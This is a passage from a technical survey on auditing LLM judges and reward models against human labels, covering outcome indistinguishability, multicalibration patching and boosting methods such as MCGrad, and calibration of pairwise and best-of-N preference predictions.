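| Samples with predictions | O(s/ε²) |
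| Oracle queries | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code, with tests of polynomial size | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

At the first two levels, each correction adds two copies of one distinguisher and a little arithmetic. The total is at most about 100 times s for ε = 0.1 and 10,000 times s for ε = 0.01. The bound doesn't depend on the complexity of human judgment. This makes the goal achievable, but it also means an evaluator can pass a simple family of tests with a very simple model of what people want.

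Oracle queries make the evaluator much larger because the distinguisher in each correction needs the evaluator's outputs on other cases. The new evaluator has to contain a copy of the old one for every query, and the old one already contains copies of its predecessors. With two queries, the bound grows by a factor of about five with each correction, so in the worst case 33 corrections can multiply the size by more than 10^23. If a test only compares a pair of answers with the same pair in reverse order, a program can compute both outputs side by side at every step, and its size grows in proportion to the number of corrections. In general, though, some exponential growth is unavoidable under plausible assumptions about hard computational problems. With access to code, the distinguishers themselves must grow with the evaluator to read it, which leads to the double exponential in the last row.

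In the first two rows, the evaluator is larger than the tests it passes. Even an auditor with much more computing power than the evaluator may fail to find the remaining errors, as Dwork and Tankala (2025) prove in *Supersimulators*. For any yes-or-no labels on random strings of n bits, there is a predictor of size s, polynomial in n, such that no distinguisher of size up to s^100 has an advantage above 0.1. Earlier work had given three arguments that a predictor must be larger than the tests it passes. Dwork and Tankala avoid them by letting s depend on the labels instead of fixing it in advance. The result has little practical use because the guaranteed upper limit on s is n to the power 10^300, but it shows that an auditor's greater computing power is not enough to make a pass evidence that the evaluator is close to the truth.

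### What a pass leaves open

An evaluator can pass every test in a family and still be wrong about every case. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which the true probability of a positive label is 1 for half of the cases and 0 for the other half, and no efficient test can tell the halves apart. An evaluator that outputs 0.5 for every case passes the efficient tests, although it is off by 0.5 each time. They describe this as learning an incorrect model that efficient inspection cannot detect.

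A judge of mathematical proofs could do the same with a weak family of tests. Suppose that half of the proofs are valid, and that the distinguishers use only length, topic and formatting, none of which is related to validity. A judge that outputs 0.5 on every proof passes with an advantage of zero. Now suppose the auditor adds a distinguisher that runs a proof checker and accepts when the proof checks and the label is 1. This distinguisher accepts 50% of cases with human labels and 25% with simulated ones, so the judge fails with an advantage of 0.25. The auditor can write the missing test in this example, but where no efficient test exists, 0.5 is also the best answer that any feasible evaluator could give.

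Dwork and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from one outcome per case, such as whether a patient survives for five years, whether the true probabilities are 0 and 1 or something in between. Auditors of LLM judges can ask two people about the same answer. If the true probabilities are all 0 or 1, two independent raters always agree, whereas two labels simulated from an output of 0.5 agree only half of the time. A distinguisher that receives both labels and accepts when they match therefore has an advantage of 0.5 against the judge of proofs, without checking any proofs. This shows that the judge's uncertainty doesn't reflect disagreement among raters, but it doesn't show which proofs are valid.

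Dwork and colleagues consider and reject a stronger condition, in which the auditor can observe the true probabilities and compare the evaluator's with them directly. When the true probabilities are close to 0 and 1, passing one very simple test would require the evaluator to be close to the truth on almost every case, which is usually impossible.

The family of tests therefore determines which errors matter. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, show that the largest advantage in a family never exceeds the average individual error, E|p*(x) − f(x)|. They see a smaller family as a way to make good use of limited data. A self-driving car that misjudges 1% of images might misjudge every serious obstruction, if these appear in fewer than 1% of images. Hu and colleagues argue that, with well-chosen tests, a predictor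 with an average error of 0.2 and a largest advantage of 0.01 can be preferable to one where both are about 0.1. This argument is good for an auditor who knows which errors are serious, but weaker for a general-purpose reward model, whose users may care about errors that the auditor never thought of.

Whether an evaluator passes also depends on how each case is represented to the distinguishers. A representation can identify every case uniquely and still lack the relevant information. Dwork and colleagues note that a genome identifies nearly everyone but does not determine who will repay a loan. Similarly, a text embedding may differ for every program without indicating whether the program runs. If the auditor later adds the results of running each program, new distinguishers become possible, and an evaluator that used to pass may fail. The developer can then continue correcting the current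 evaluator, and the limit on the total number of corrections still applies because each one brings the outputs closer to the true probabilities.

### From labels to generated text

*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends OI from yes-or-no labels to outcomes with many possible values, such as a rating from one to five or the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its algorithm makes predictions one at a time, and the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. In the paper's language example, the tests are linear functions of an embedding of the preceding text. If the embeddings and the tests' weights have length at most 1, then after 10,000 tokens each test's average on the real tokens is within 0.04 of its average on the predicted ones. As with yes-or-no labels, passing the tests does not guarantee that the predicted distribution is close to the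 real one, a point Farina and Perdomo stress.

Ordinary language model training may lead to a similar guarantee without any explicit tests. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, consider a distinguisher that receives the beginning of a real document and the next k tokens, which come either from the document or from the model. Its advantage is the difference between its acceptance rates in the two situations, averaged over all positions in the document. The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. For a fixed vocabulary, a developer who minimizes the next-token loss at only two model sizes obtains, with probability at least 0.9, a model with two properties:

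- no distinguisher that is itself an RNN with at most ℓ nodes and a running time of at most τ has an advantage above ε;
- the model has O((k²/ε⁴)(ℓ + k)) nodes, however long the documents are, and a running time of τ · (k2^k)^O(k/ε²).

The proof turns a successful distinguisher into a better model. If a distinguisher has advantage α, making the continuations it associates with the model less likely lowers the loss per token by at least α²/4k. The improved model is only moderately larger. So if the next model size up lowers the loss by less than ε²/4k, no distinguisher within the limits can have an advantage above ε. The loss can fall by that much only a limited number of times before it reaches zero. A developer who picks the starting size at random from a long enough list is therefore unlikely to see such a fall at the next size, and doesn't need to know what the distinguishers are.

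The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each size, which gradient descent does not guarantee, and that the beginnings of documents come from the training distribution. It gives no estimate of how much training data is needed. The running time is also too long for any computer, because the exponent k/ε² is 10,000 when k = 100 and ε = 0.1. Cao and Vempala think that such running times are unavoidable for some texts. A small program can check that a list of primes multiplies to m, but a model that completes "m =" with those primes must factor m, which researchers believe is intractable. The result is therefore better evidence about why next-token training teaches long-range structure than about what any existing model can do.

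The result is also about imitation. Cao and Vempala observe that measures of correctness or factuality act as distinguishers, so if every derivation in the training data is correct, a model that passes a small correctness test must nearly always be correct too. If 30% of the answers in the training data contain an error that a small program can spot, however, a model that passes must make such errors about 30% of the time. A model that never made them would fail, because the program would distinguish its answers from the training data with an advantage of 0.3. But an evaluator has to predict how people will judge an answer, whether or not the answer resembles the training data. Cao and Vempala compare the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback to a distinguisher, since it learns to separate the outputs that people prefer from the others. In an audit, the reward model is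 instead the object under test, and the distinguishers check its probabilities against human labels.

When a language model learns to judge from documents that contain a prompt, an answer and a human verdict, the verdict is another token to predict, so the theorem covers it. But the advantage is an average over all positions in the document. If the verdict is one token in 500, a distinguisher that uses only the verdicts can have an advantage as large as 500ε. With ε = 0.001, human and simulated verdicts could differ by 0.5 on such a test, even though the model imitates the documents almost perfectly overall.

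## Finding a violated group and repairing the evaluator

If an auditor finds that a judge overrates long answers by ten points, the auditor can subtract ten points from its scores for them. Repeating this for every group and confidence band where the judge is wrong makes the judge multicalibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the process ends after a limited number of corrections, however many groups there are.

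### The patching algorithm

The algorithm needs an evaluator f, a set of cases with human labels, and a group class. The auditor also chooses a tolerance α and a minimum mass m₀, below which an error is too rare to correct. The steps are:

1. Compute the residual Y − f(x) for every labeled case.
2. Sort the cases into confidence bands by the evaluator's current output.
3. Search for a group and a band whose overlap has a mass of at least m₀ and an average residual above α or below −α.
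4. If there is one, add its average residual to the output of every case in the overlap, and cut off any result below 0 or above 1. This correction is the patch.
5. Return to step 1 with the patched evaluator, and stop when the search finds nothing.

For multiaccuracy, the auditor leaves out the bands and patches whole groups. The auditor can check every group in step 3 if the list is short, but searching a rich class of groups can be computationally hard.

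The repaired evaluator is the original evaluator plus an ordered list of patches. To score a new answer, a program runs the original evaluator and then goes through the list in order, applying each patch whose group contains the answer and whose band contains its current score. The auditor doesn't need to retrain the judge or see its weights.

Take the earlier judge that outputs 0.7 in all four equally common cells of code and length, although the correct value is 0.9 for long answers with code and short ones without, and 0.5 for the other two cells. The group class now includes "long answers with code" as well as code, no code, long and short. If the auditor knows the exact averages, the repair can go like this:

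| Patch | Group | Band | Average residual | New output | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 0.7 everywhere | 0.21 |
| 1 | Long with code | 0.7 | +0.2 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Code | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 3 | Long | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 4 | Short | 0.7 | +0.2 | 0.9 | 0.17 |

The first patch fixes one error but raises the judge's average output on answers with code from 0.7, which was correct, to 0.8. The auditor therefore has to recheck groups that passed earlier.

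The second patch removes the new error. Its group is "code", but it affects only short answers because the first patch had already moved the long answers with code out of the 0.7 band. The bands therefore let the algorithm separate cells that have no group of their own in the class. After four patches, the judge is right in every cell.

### Why patching stops

Every patch lowers the Brier score, and the Brier score cannot fall below zero. Let S be the overlap of the group and band, m its mass, and δ the average residual in S. The patch replaces f with f + δ on S, so the Brier score falls by

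m · E[(Y − f)² − (Y − f − δ)² | S] = m · (2δ · E[Y − f | S] − δ²) = mδ².

The last step uses E[Y − f | S] = δ. For the first patch in the table, the drop is 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. Clipping outputs to [0, 1] can reduce the error further but never increase it, because every label is 0 or 1.

Since the algorithm patches only where m is at least m₀ and the gap exceeds α, each patch lowers the Brier score by more than m₀α². An evaluator that starts with a Brier score of B therefore needs fewer than B/(m₀α²) patches. With B = 0.21, m₀ = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the limit is 2,100 patches. The bound is much larger if the auditor also corrects small bands of small groups. If the smallest group holds 1% of cases and the smallest band that counts holds 1% of that group, m₀ is 0.0001 and the limit is 210,000.

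The same argument shows that repair need not make an evaluator less accurate overall. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a repaired predictor's squared error exceeds the original's by at most an amount proportional to α. If the repair changes the outputs a lot, it lowers the error.

So far the auditor has known δ exactly. With a limited number of labels, the auditor has only an estimate d, and the drop in the Brier score becomes

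m · (2dδ − d²) = m · (δ² − (d − δ)²).

A patch therefore helps only if the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the gap itself. Suppose an overlap contains 25 labels and the judge outputs 0.7 there. The estimate has a variance of about 0.0084, or a standard error of 0.09. If the true gap is 0.02, its square is 0.0004, well below the variance, so correcting by the estimated gap makes the judge worse on average. The methods differ mainly in how they find violations and how they avoid such patches.

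### Histogram binning and boosting

Histogram binning, the simplest way to recalibrate a model, sorts the outputs into bands and replaces every output in a band with the average label there. Detommaso and colleagues apply an iterative, greedy version to the confidence scores of language models, with groups that come from clusters of text embeddings or from a language model's annotations. Like the patching algorithm, it corrects one group and band at a time. To limit overfitting, it also stops when the overlap of group and band becomes too small or when the squared error on held-out cases no longer falls, as Hansen, Devic and colleagues explain in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024). They instead run the patching algorithm with several values of α and keep the version with the lowest group error on held-out cases, which they expect to work about as well.

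Boosting replaces the search through a list with a small model trained to predict the residuals. If a shallow decision tree can predict them even slightly, the tree has found a pattern in the evaluator's errors, and the algorithm adds a fraction of the tree's prediction to the output. It then trains another tree on the remaining residuals. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) gives a general version that includes several earlier algorithms as special cases. This version takes an initial predictor, a procedure for fitting corrections, and two sets of labeled cases, one for calibration and one for validation. It fits candidate corrections on the calibration set, then uses the validation set to pick the worst violation and decide when to stop. A candidate that only fits noise in the calibration set should correlate little with the validation residuals.

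Ye and Li also identify the groups on which the boosted predictor ends up right. If the corrections are constants on a fixed list of groups, these are the groups on the list and their weighted sums. If the corrections are trees, the groups include everything that sums of such trees can approximate, which may be a far richer class than single trees.

How much a finished search guarantees depends on how good it is. Ye and Li assume that each correction has at least a share κ of the best available correlation with the residuals, after adjusting for size. If the algorithm stops at threshold α, and there are enough labels, the average residual on a group of mass m in the richer class is at most

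2α / (κ√m).

With α = 0.01 and κ = 0.5, this is 0.06 for a group with half of the cases and 0.4 for a group with 1% of them. Like a joint bound, it is weak for rare groups.

In simulations with a linear starting model and tree-based corrections, Ye and Li found that too many corrections led to overfitting. The best stopping point depended on the total size of the corrections and hardly at all on the size of each step, and it came later with more calibration data. Cross-validation chose the stopping point well in all settings. Stopping once the error on a separate monitoring set no longer improved did slightly worse, because holding out that set left less data for the repair. Finer bands and more groups improved calibration but sometimes raised the overall error slightly, especially where they left few cases per cell.

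The type of correction also mattered. Adding a constant to each band hardly helped until the algorithm could treat four demographic groups separately. The constants then reduced bias on those groups but did little for overall error, whereas using trees reduced both.

### MCGrad

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a boosting algorithm that Meta has applied to hundreds of its models. The algorithm needs a base predictor, labeled cases and features for each case, but not a list of groups. Engineers at Meta often struggled to define relevant groups, and few would accept a method that needed tuning or might lower a model's accuracy.

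MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the previous ones. Each leaf of a tree is a group, such as "more than 500 words and contains code". MCGrad also gives the trees the predictor's current output as a feature, so a leaf can be a group within a confidence band, such as "more than 500 words, with an output between 0.7 and 0.8".

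One round of boosting brings the average residual close to zero in such leaves, but the leaves are defined by the old outputs. The corrected outputs may fall into different bands and be wrong there, so MCGrad starts another round with the corrected outputs as the feature. If the outputs stop changing, the old and new bands coincide, and the predictor is multicalibrated on every group that the trees can express. On four large census datasets, this took 20 to 35 rounds. When Tax and colleagues allowed only one round, the group error more than doubled on six of their eleven datasets.

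Three rules limit overfitting:

- After each round, MCGrad computes the log loss (the average of −log of the probability given to the actual label) on held-out cases, and it stops when the loss no longer falls. If the first round doesn't help, it returns the original predictor unchanged. Otherwise it repeats the chosen number of rounds on all the data.
- Each leaf must contain at least 160 cases.
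- The sum of f(x)(1 − f(x)) over the cases in a leaf must be at least 20.

The last rule matters for outputs close to 0 or 1. A leaf with very low outputs may contain no positive labels by chance, and the trees could then lower the training log loss by pushing those outputs to zero. A leaf needs about 80 cases to reach a sum of 20 when its outputs are near 0.5, and about 2,000 when they are near 0.99.

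MCGrad is also fast. In a test by Tax and colleagues with 1,000 groups, it took 0.02 milliseconds per prediction, compared with about 5 for the patching algorithm. The difference matters for a service that makes a million predictions per second, but hardly for an LLM judge, which takes much longer than 5 milliseconds to read two answers. MCGrad handles only yes-or-no labels. It can in principle use text embeddings as features, but Tax and colleagues did not test this.

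### When repair is unnecessary

Hansen and colleagues ran the first large study of whether models need this kind of repair. They trained more than 1,000 models on five tabular datasets, on subjects such as income, mortgages and medical visits, and tested larger models on two image and two text datasets. For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, each with at least 0.5% of the cases. They compared the uncorrected models with models corrected by ordinary recalibration, the patching algorithm, or a newer family of algorithms based on two-player games. They mainly measured the worst group's calibration error, smoothing over nearby outputs instead of sorting them into bins.

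On the tabular data, models that were well calibrated from the start tended to be roughly multicalibrated too. For example, a small neural network that predicted medical visits had a worst-group error of 0.086. Patching raised this to 0.104, while the game-based repair lowered it to 0.076, an improvement within the margin of error. Uncalibrated models improved much more. Patching lowered the worst-group error of naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats all features as independent, from 0.287 to 0.104.

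However, isotonic regression gave naive Bayes nearly the same error, 0.122. This ordinary recalibration method fits a rising step function from outputs to probabilities and ignores groups. Patching also probably replaced the models instead of correcting them. All six types of model had exactly the same errors and accuracy after patching, likely because the best setting gave all the training data to the patching algorithm and none to the original model.

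Patching did better on images and text, where it lowered the worst-group error in five of six experiments. For DistilBERT, a small language model that Hansen and colleagues trained to recognize toxic comments, patching lowered the error from 0.060 to 0.043, though isotonic regression lowered it to 0.032. For a network that classified Amazon reviews, patching halved the error from 0.094 to 0.047, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.078. But patching also lowered this network's accuracy from 86.7% to 84.8%.

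There is a theoretical reason why trained models often need no repair. Training minimizes the loss, and patching a real violation lowers the loss, so if the model is flexible enough to represent the patch, successful training should already have included it. Hansen and colleagues cite proofs that, under idealized training, minimizing the loss over large neural networks gives multicalibration on all groups that certain smaller networks can compute.

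Tax and colleagues dispute two of the study's conclusions: that isotonic regression is often competitive, and that practitioners may have to trade accuracy for multicalibration. Their results include the same measure of worst-group error, for a logistic regression model before and after repair:

| Dataset | Cases | Before | Isotonic regression | Patching | MCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical visits | 11,079 | 0.082 | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.076 |
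| Credit default | 30,000 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Mortgages | 114,185 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| Travel time | 1,458,542 | 0.169 | 0.203 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Health insurance | 3,207,990 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.032 | 0.011 |

On the two smallest datasets, no method improves much on the original model, which matches the earlier finding. The results differ on the census data on travel time and health insurance, which have over a million cases each. Isotonic regression doesn't help there, but the two methods that correct groups remove most of the error. Real violations are easier to distinguish from noise in large datasets. Logistic regression also just adds up the effects of separate features, so it can't learn, for example, that people like long answers only when there is code. Some of MCGrad's gain in accuracy on these datasets probably comes from adding a stronger model to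 a weak one. In simulations by Ye and Li, ordinary boosting without any calibration constraint had the lowest overall error.

Meta's production models are a harder test because many of them were already strong. In online tests of 27 models based on boosted trees, all already recalibrated by a standard method, adding MCGrad improved 24. On another platform, MCGrad lowered the log loss for 88.7% of 120 models and the ECE for 86%, with median reductions of 1.4% and 54% respectively. At the tenth percentile, counting from the worst result, the ECE rose by 7.6%. Tax and colleagues traced most of a sample of the failures to engineers' mistakes, such as drawing training and test data from different populations. These figures are averages over all cases, so they show that repair rarely did harm but don't measure how much the errors on particular groups fell.

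An accurate model may still need repair. In Ye and Li's simulations, random forests often had a lower overall error than a linear model but a larger bias on demographic groups.

The 2024 study is weak evidence that LLM judges are multicalibrated. Its largest model had 90 million parameters, far fewer than the judges of 2026. It defined its text groups by words in the input, such as "book" or "Muslim", and none by the length or order of answers. Most importantly, Hansen and colleagues fitted every model to labels from the same source as the test labels, whereas developers often use an LLM judge without fitting it to the raters whose verdicts it should predict. In that case, no training has corrected even the judge's simple errors relative to those raters. The study is better evidence about reward models whose training comparisons come from the same raters and the same kinds of prompts as the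 audit.

Hansen and colleagues recommend starting with isotonic regression or another ordinary calibration method, which takes little computation and no tuning, and trying multicalibration repair only if the worst group's error is still unacceptable. In their experiments, a full search over multicalibration settings took one to two hours per model with 100,000 cases, and many settings brought no improvement.

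### Testing the repaired evaluator

An audit without repair tests a fixed evaluator. The auditor chooses the groups and bands, collects labels and computes the average residuals. Some will be large by chance. Suppose a judge outputs 0.7 and is exactly right in 100 combinations of group and band, with 50 labels in each. The average residual will be more than 0.1 above or below zero in about nine of them. The auditor can allow for this by raising the threshold for flagging a violation, because they know the number of checks in advance.

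Repair produces a new evaluator, which the auditor can't reliably test on the labels used to repair it. With a tolerance of 0.1, the patching algorithm would shift the judge's outputs in those nine combinations by at least 0.12. If the combinations don't overlap, the patched judge would look perfect in all nine on the old labels but would be wrong by 0.12 or more in each on new labels. To detect these errors, the auditor needs labels that weren't used to choose the patches or decide when to stop.

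The algorithm faces a similar problem while running. For multiaccuracy, the groups stay the same, so one sample can serve for every check if it is large enough for the whole list. For multicalibration, each patch moves cases into new bands, so later checks use sets of cases that depend on the labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider drawing a fresh sample for every patch, which is safe but takes a lot of data, and then show how to reuse one sample. The algorithm submits the evaluator's average output on a group and band, and a separate mechanism compares it with the labels. If the two are close, the mechanism returns only a confirmation. Otherwise it returns a corrected value with some random noise. This limits the influence of any single label on the patches, so the repair carries over to new cases. Practical methods usually lack this protection and rely on held-out data.

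The evaluator's training data are a poor source of labels for repairing it. A neural network can fit its training cases so closely that its residuals on them are near zero, so the auditor finds nothing to correct. Hansen and colleagues tested this by using all the available data both to train models and to repair them. On the mortgage data, this mostly worked as well as using separate labels, and in one case better. On the credit data, reusing the training data raised the worst-group error of many repaired models by 0.05 to 0.1. This is a reason to repair a reward model on comparisons held out from its training.

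However, reserving labels for repair leaves fewer for training. For a neural network on the mortgage data, Hansen and colleagues got the lowest worst-group error when they reserved 40% of the training data for repair, but the highest accuracy when they reserved 10%. Accuracy was about two percentage points lower at 40% than at 10%. A team that uses an existing LLM judge doesn't have to train it, so it can divide all its human labels between repair and the final test.

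## What a reward model must predict before it can be audited

A raw reward has no residual, because no human label could show that a reward of 2 should have been 1.5. Before auditors can search for groups where calibration fails, they must turn the reward into a prediction about something people can observe. The prediction might be which of two responses people prefer, whether a response is correct, or which of several responses people consider best. A reward model can pass an audit on one of these targets and fail on another. Developers also convert rewards into ranks and call the result calibrated, although the conversion uses no human labels.

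### Preferences, correctness and ranks

Preference is the most natural target for a reward model, because its training data usually consist of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a difference between two rewards into a probability, but a model that orders responses well may still be overconfident. *WildReward* (2026) corrects the scale with Platt scaling, which fits two constants, a and b, to labeled pairs:

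confidence = σ(a × difference in reward + b).

Fitting on half of a benchmark's pairs and testing on the other half gave an expected calibration error below 3%. An auditor who uses this formula for the probability that A beats B should set b to zero, because with b = 0.2, for example, two responses with equal rewards would each have a 55% chance of beating the other.

Comparisons don't reveal whether a response is correct. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, people may still prefer one of them 90% of the time. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) shows what extra information would be enough. Let Y be 1 if a response is correct, f(x) the predicted probability of this, and π the overall share of correct responses. Then the joint error on a group g is

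E[g(x)(Y − f(x))] = E₊[g(x)(1 − (1 − π)f(x))] − E₋[g(x)(1 − π + πf(x))],

where E₊ averages over preferred responses and E₋ over rejected ones. The auditor needs π but no correctness label for any particular response.

The formula assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent and that people never prefer an incorrect response to a correct one. Responses to the same prompt violate the first assumption because they share its difficulty. Suppose half of the prompts are so easy that every response is correct, and the other half are so hard that every response is incorrect. An evaluator that outputs 1 on the easy prompts is right, but the formula gives a joint error of −0.25 on them, as if only half of those responses were correct. Collecting correctness labels directly is safer for reward models.

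Knowing which responses are correct doesn't determine which ones people prefer either. If two answers are both correct but one is clearer, people may prefer the clearer one 80% of the time, even though both have the same probability of being correct.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibrated" in a different sense. Its calibrated reward for a response is the share of a base policy's responses to the same prompt that get a lower reward, counting ties as half. Converting rewards to these ranks keeps the order of the responses to each prompt, and any increasing transformation of the rewards gives the same ranks. If there are no ties, the ranks of the base policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. This puts different prompts on a common scale, which is useful in training.

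This definition doesn't use human labels, so a reward model that always preferred the worst response would also have evenly spread ranks. When Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts, the raw rewards differed from the ranks by amounts that varied by prompt. They call this miscalibration, but it doesn't show that the model disagreed with people. The ranks are also estimates. With 100 sampled responses per prompt, the paper's error bound guarantees that they are within about 0.14 of their true values with 95% probability.

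Even a perfect reward model could fail an audit that checks a response's rank against how often people prefer it to a random response from the base policy. If all responses to a prompt are nearly equally good, the best one has a rank close to 1 but may win only 55% of comparisons.

### Picking the best of several responses

Best-of-N sampling requires the best response out of several, and correct pairwise probabilities are not enough to predict it. For several responses to one prompt, the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry formula, called the Plackett-Luce model, is

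P(response i is best) = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ).

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, prove that calibration on pairs and calibration on the top choice do not imply each other. A reward model that gives three responses equal rewards shows why. The first row below contains its predictions, and the other two describe populations that it might face:

| | Best: A, B, C | A over B | A over C | B over C |
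|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from equal rewards | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Half rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A third each rank them A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In the population split between two opposite rankings, the model predicts every pair correctly but is wrong about the top choice, because nobody considers B the best. In the population with three rankings, it is right about the top choice and wrong about every pair. Collecting more pairwise comparisons would not reveal the error about B, because a population that held all six possible rankings equally often would give the same pairwise results as the split population. To detect the error, the auditor has to ask people to choose the best of the three.

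Thies and colleagues measured top-choice calibration on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four responses, one of them correct. They tested the Bradley-Terry models on the benchmark's leaderboard, leaving out the "Ties" category, which allows several correct answers. For each model they pooled the predicted probabilities for all four positions, sorted them into ten bins, and computed the expected calibration error (ECE).

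Models with a lower calibration error tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for the overall leaderboard score. Among the categories, it was strongest for Focus (whether the model detects off-topic responses) and Safety, and weakest for Math and for Precise Instruction Following, which tests verifiable constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence tracks correctness less well in the latter two because one small mistake can ruin a proof or break a constraint, whereas quality is more gradual in Focus and Safety.

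These results provide little information about errors on groups. The category figures measure how closely a model's calibration is related to its score in each category, not how well calibrated it is on mathematics, for example. Low calibration error also doesn't require accuracy, since a model that gives all four responses the same reward outputs 0.25 for each and has an ECE of zero. The labels record correctness, but most of these models were trained on preferences, so a model that accurately predicts people's choices could look underconfident here. The formula in the paper's appendix also divides each raw reward by the sum of the four without exponentiating it first. Rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1 would then give "probabilities" of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so the results are meaningful only if the actual code exponentiated the rewards.

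### What patching can break

Probabilities computed from rewards are automatically consistent. If A beats B with probability 0.6, then B beats A with probability 0.4. If A is favored over B and B over C, then A is favored over C. Adjusting the probabilities directly can break both properties.

Suppose a judge gives the longer of two coding answers a 0.6 chance of winning in either order, but people prefer it 70% of the time. The auditor adds 0.1 for the group "coding questions where the longer answer comes first". The judge now gives the longer answer 0.7 when it comes first, but still gives the shorter answer 0.4 when the order is swapped, so the two probabilities add up to 1.1 instead of 1.

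The auditor can fix this by patching both orders at once. Whenever they add 0.1 on a group and confidence band, they subtract 0.1 on the mirrored group and band, which here means "coding questions where the longer answer comes second" with an output of 0.4. To get labels for both, they can duplicate every labeled pair with the answers swapped and the label reversed, assuming that raters would have given the same verdict in the other order. Averaging the patched 0.7 with the 0.6 implied by the other order would also restore consistency, but the result of 0.65 undoes half of the repair.

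In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same duplication to train two small judges to predict the share of a population that prefers the second response. Consistency under swapping improved by 7 to 81%. For one judge, Gemma-2-9B, the best training method reduced the average squared distance between the predicted and actual shares to 0.076. Temperature scaling, which rescales the judge's confidence with a single constant, reached 0.084 but had a slightly lower ECE (0.083 versus 0.088). The "population" was Gemini 2.5 Flash playing random personas, so the experiment is evidence about the training method but not about how well the judges predict people's preferences.

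Cycles are harder to remove. Suppose three answers start with equal rewards. A is longer than B, B cites more sources than C, and C is friendlier than A. If people prefer the longer, better-sourced or friendlier answer 60% of the time on average, three separate patches produce

P(A over B) = P(B over C) = P(C over A) = 0.6.

If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.6, the Bradley-Terry formula requires a reward difference of about 0.41 for each pair. These differences add up to 1.22, but reward differences around a cycle must add up to zero. No other formula helps, because A would still need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some reward function can reproduce the majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycles. Bradley-Terry also restricts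 the probabilities. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.6 each, A must beat C with probability 0.69.

A cycle can be correct even when each person's preferences are consistent. If three people rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A consistent person can hold at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three probabilities can add up to at most 2. Consistent people could therefore produce the cycle of 0.6s but not a cycle of 0.7s. If patching produces a cycle of 0.7s, either the patches are wrong about these answers or some people contradict themselves.

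LLM judges produce cycles too. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were generally more cyclic when the compared models were closer in quality, and that the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts were more cyclic than GPT-4 Turbo's. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) traces such cycles to judges that weigh several objectives, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains them as mixtures of individually consistent orderings, like those of the three people above.

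An auditor who needs a ranking can correct the reward instead of the probability, for example by subtracting 0.3 from the reward of every response over 500 words. The two preference probabilities for each pair of responses still sum to one, and the preferences still don't form cycles. But the correction can depend only on the prompt and one response, so it can't fix an error that arises only when two particular kinds of response are compared.

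Another option is to patch the probabilities and then fit the closest set of rewards, but the fitting may undo the repair. For the cycle of 0.6s, the best fit is three equal rewards, so every pair is again wrong by 0.1. Thies and colleagues saw a similar loss of calibration on rankings of films and political parties. A method that predicted each pair separately was well calibrated, but became poorly calibrated once they fitted a single score per item to its predictions.

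The auditor can also keep the cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) discusses models that compute a score s(A, B) for each pair, with s(B, A) = −s(A, B). The two probabilities σ(s) still sum to 1, but the scores can form a cycle, so there may be no best response to select. *Back to Blackwell* describes methods for finding the policy with the best win rate against its toughest opponent. For the cycle of 0.6s, that policy picks one of the three answers at random and wins half the time against any of them, whereas always giving A wins only 40% of the time against C. Keeping the cycles is reasonable for comparing two models on a benchmark, but best-of-N sampling needs an order, so patching the reward makes more sense there.

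### When people disagree

A predicted preference probability can be correct on average across raters but wrong for every individual rater. Suppose half of the raters prefer the first response with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. An evaluator that outputs 0.6 has an average residual of zero on every group defined by prompts and responses, because no such group separates the two kinds of rater.

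*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary training leads to this average, because the usual loss is lowest when a single reward model matches the average preference, weighted by each subpopulation's share of the data. The paper also proves a lower bound on how far that reward model must be from the best one for a given subpopulation. The bound is larger for smaller subpopulations and for those with more distinctive preferences. If the second group of raters above made up only 20% of the total, the average would rise to 0.78, which is 0.48 above that group's 0.3.

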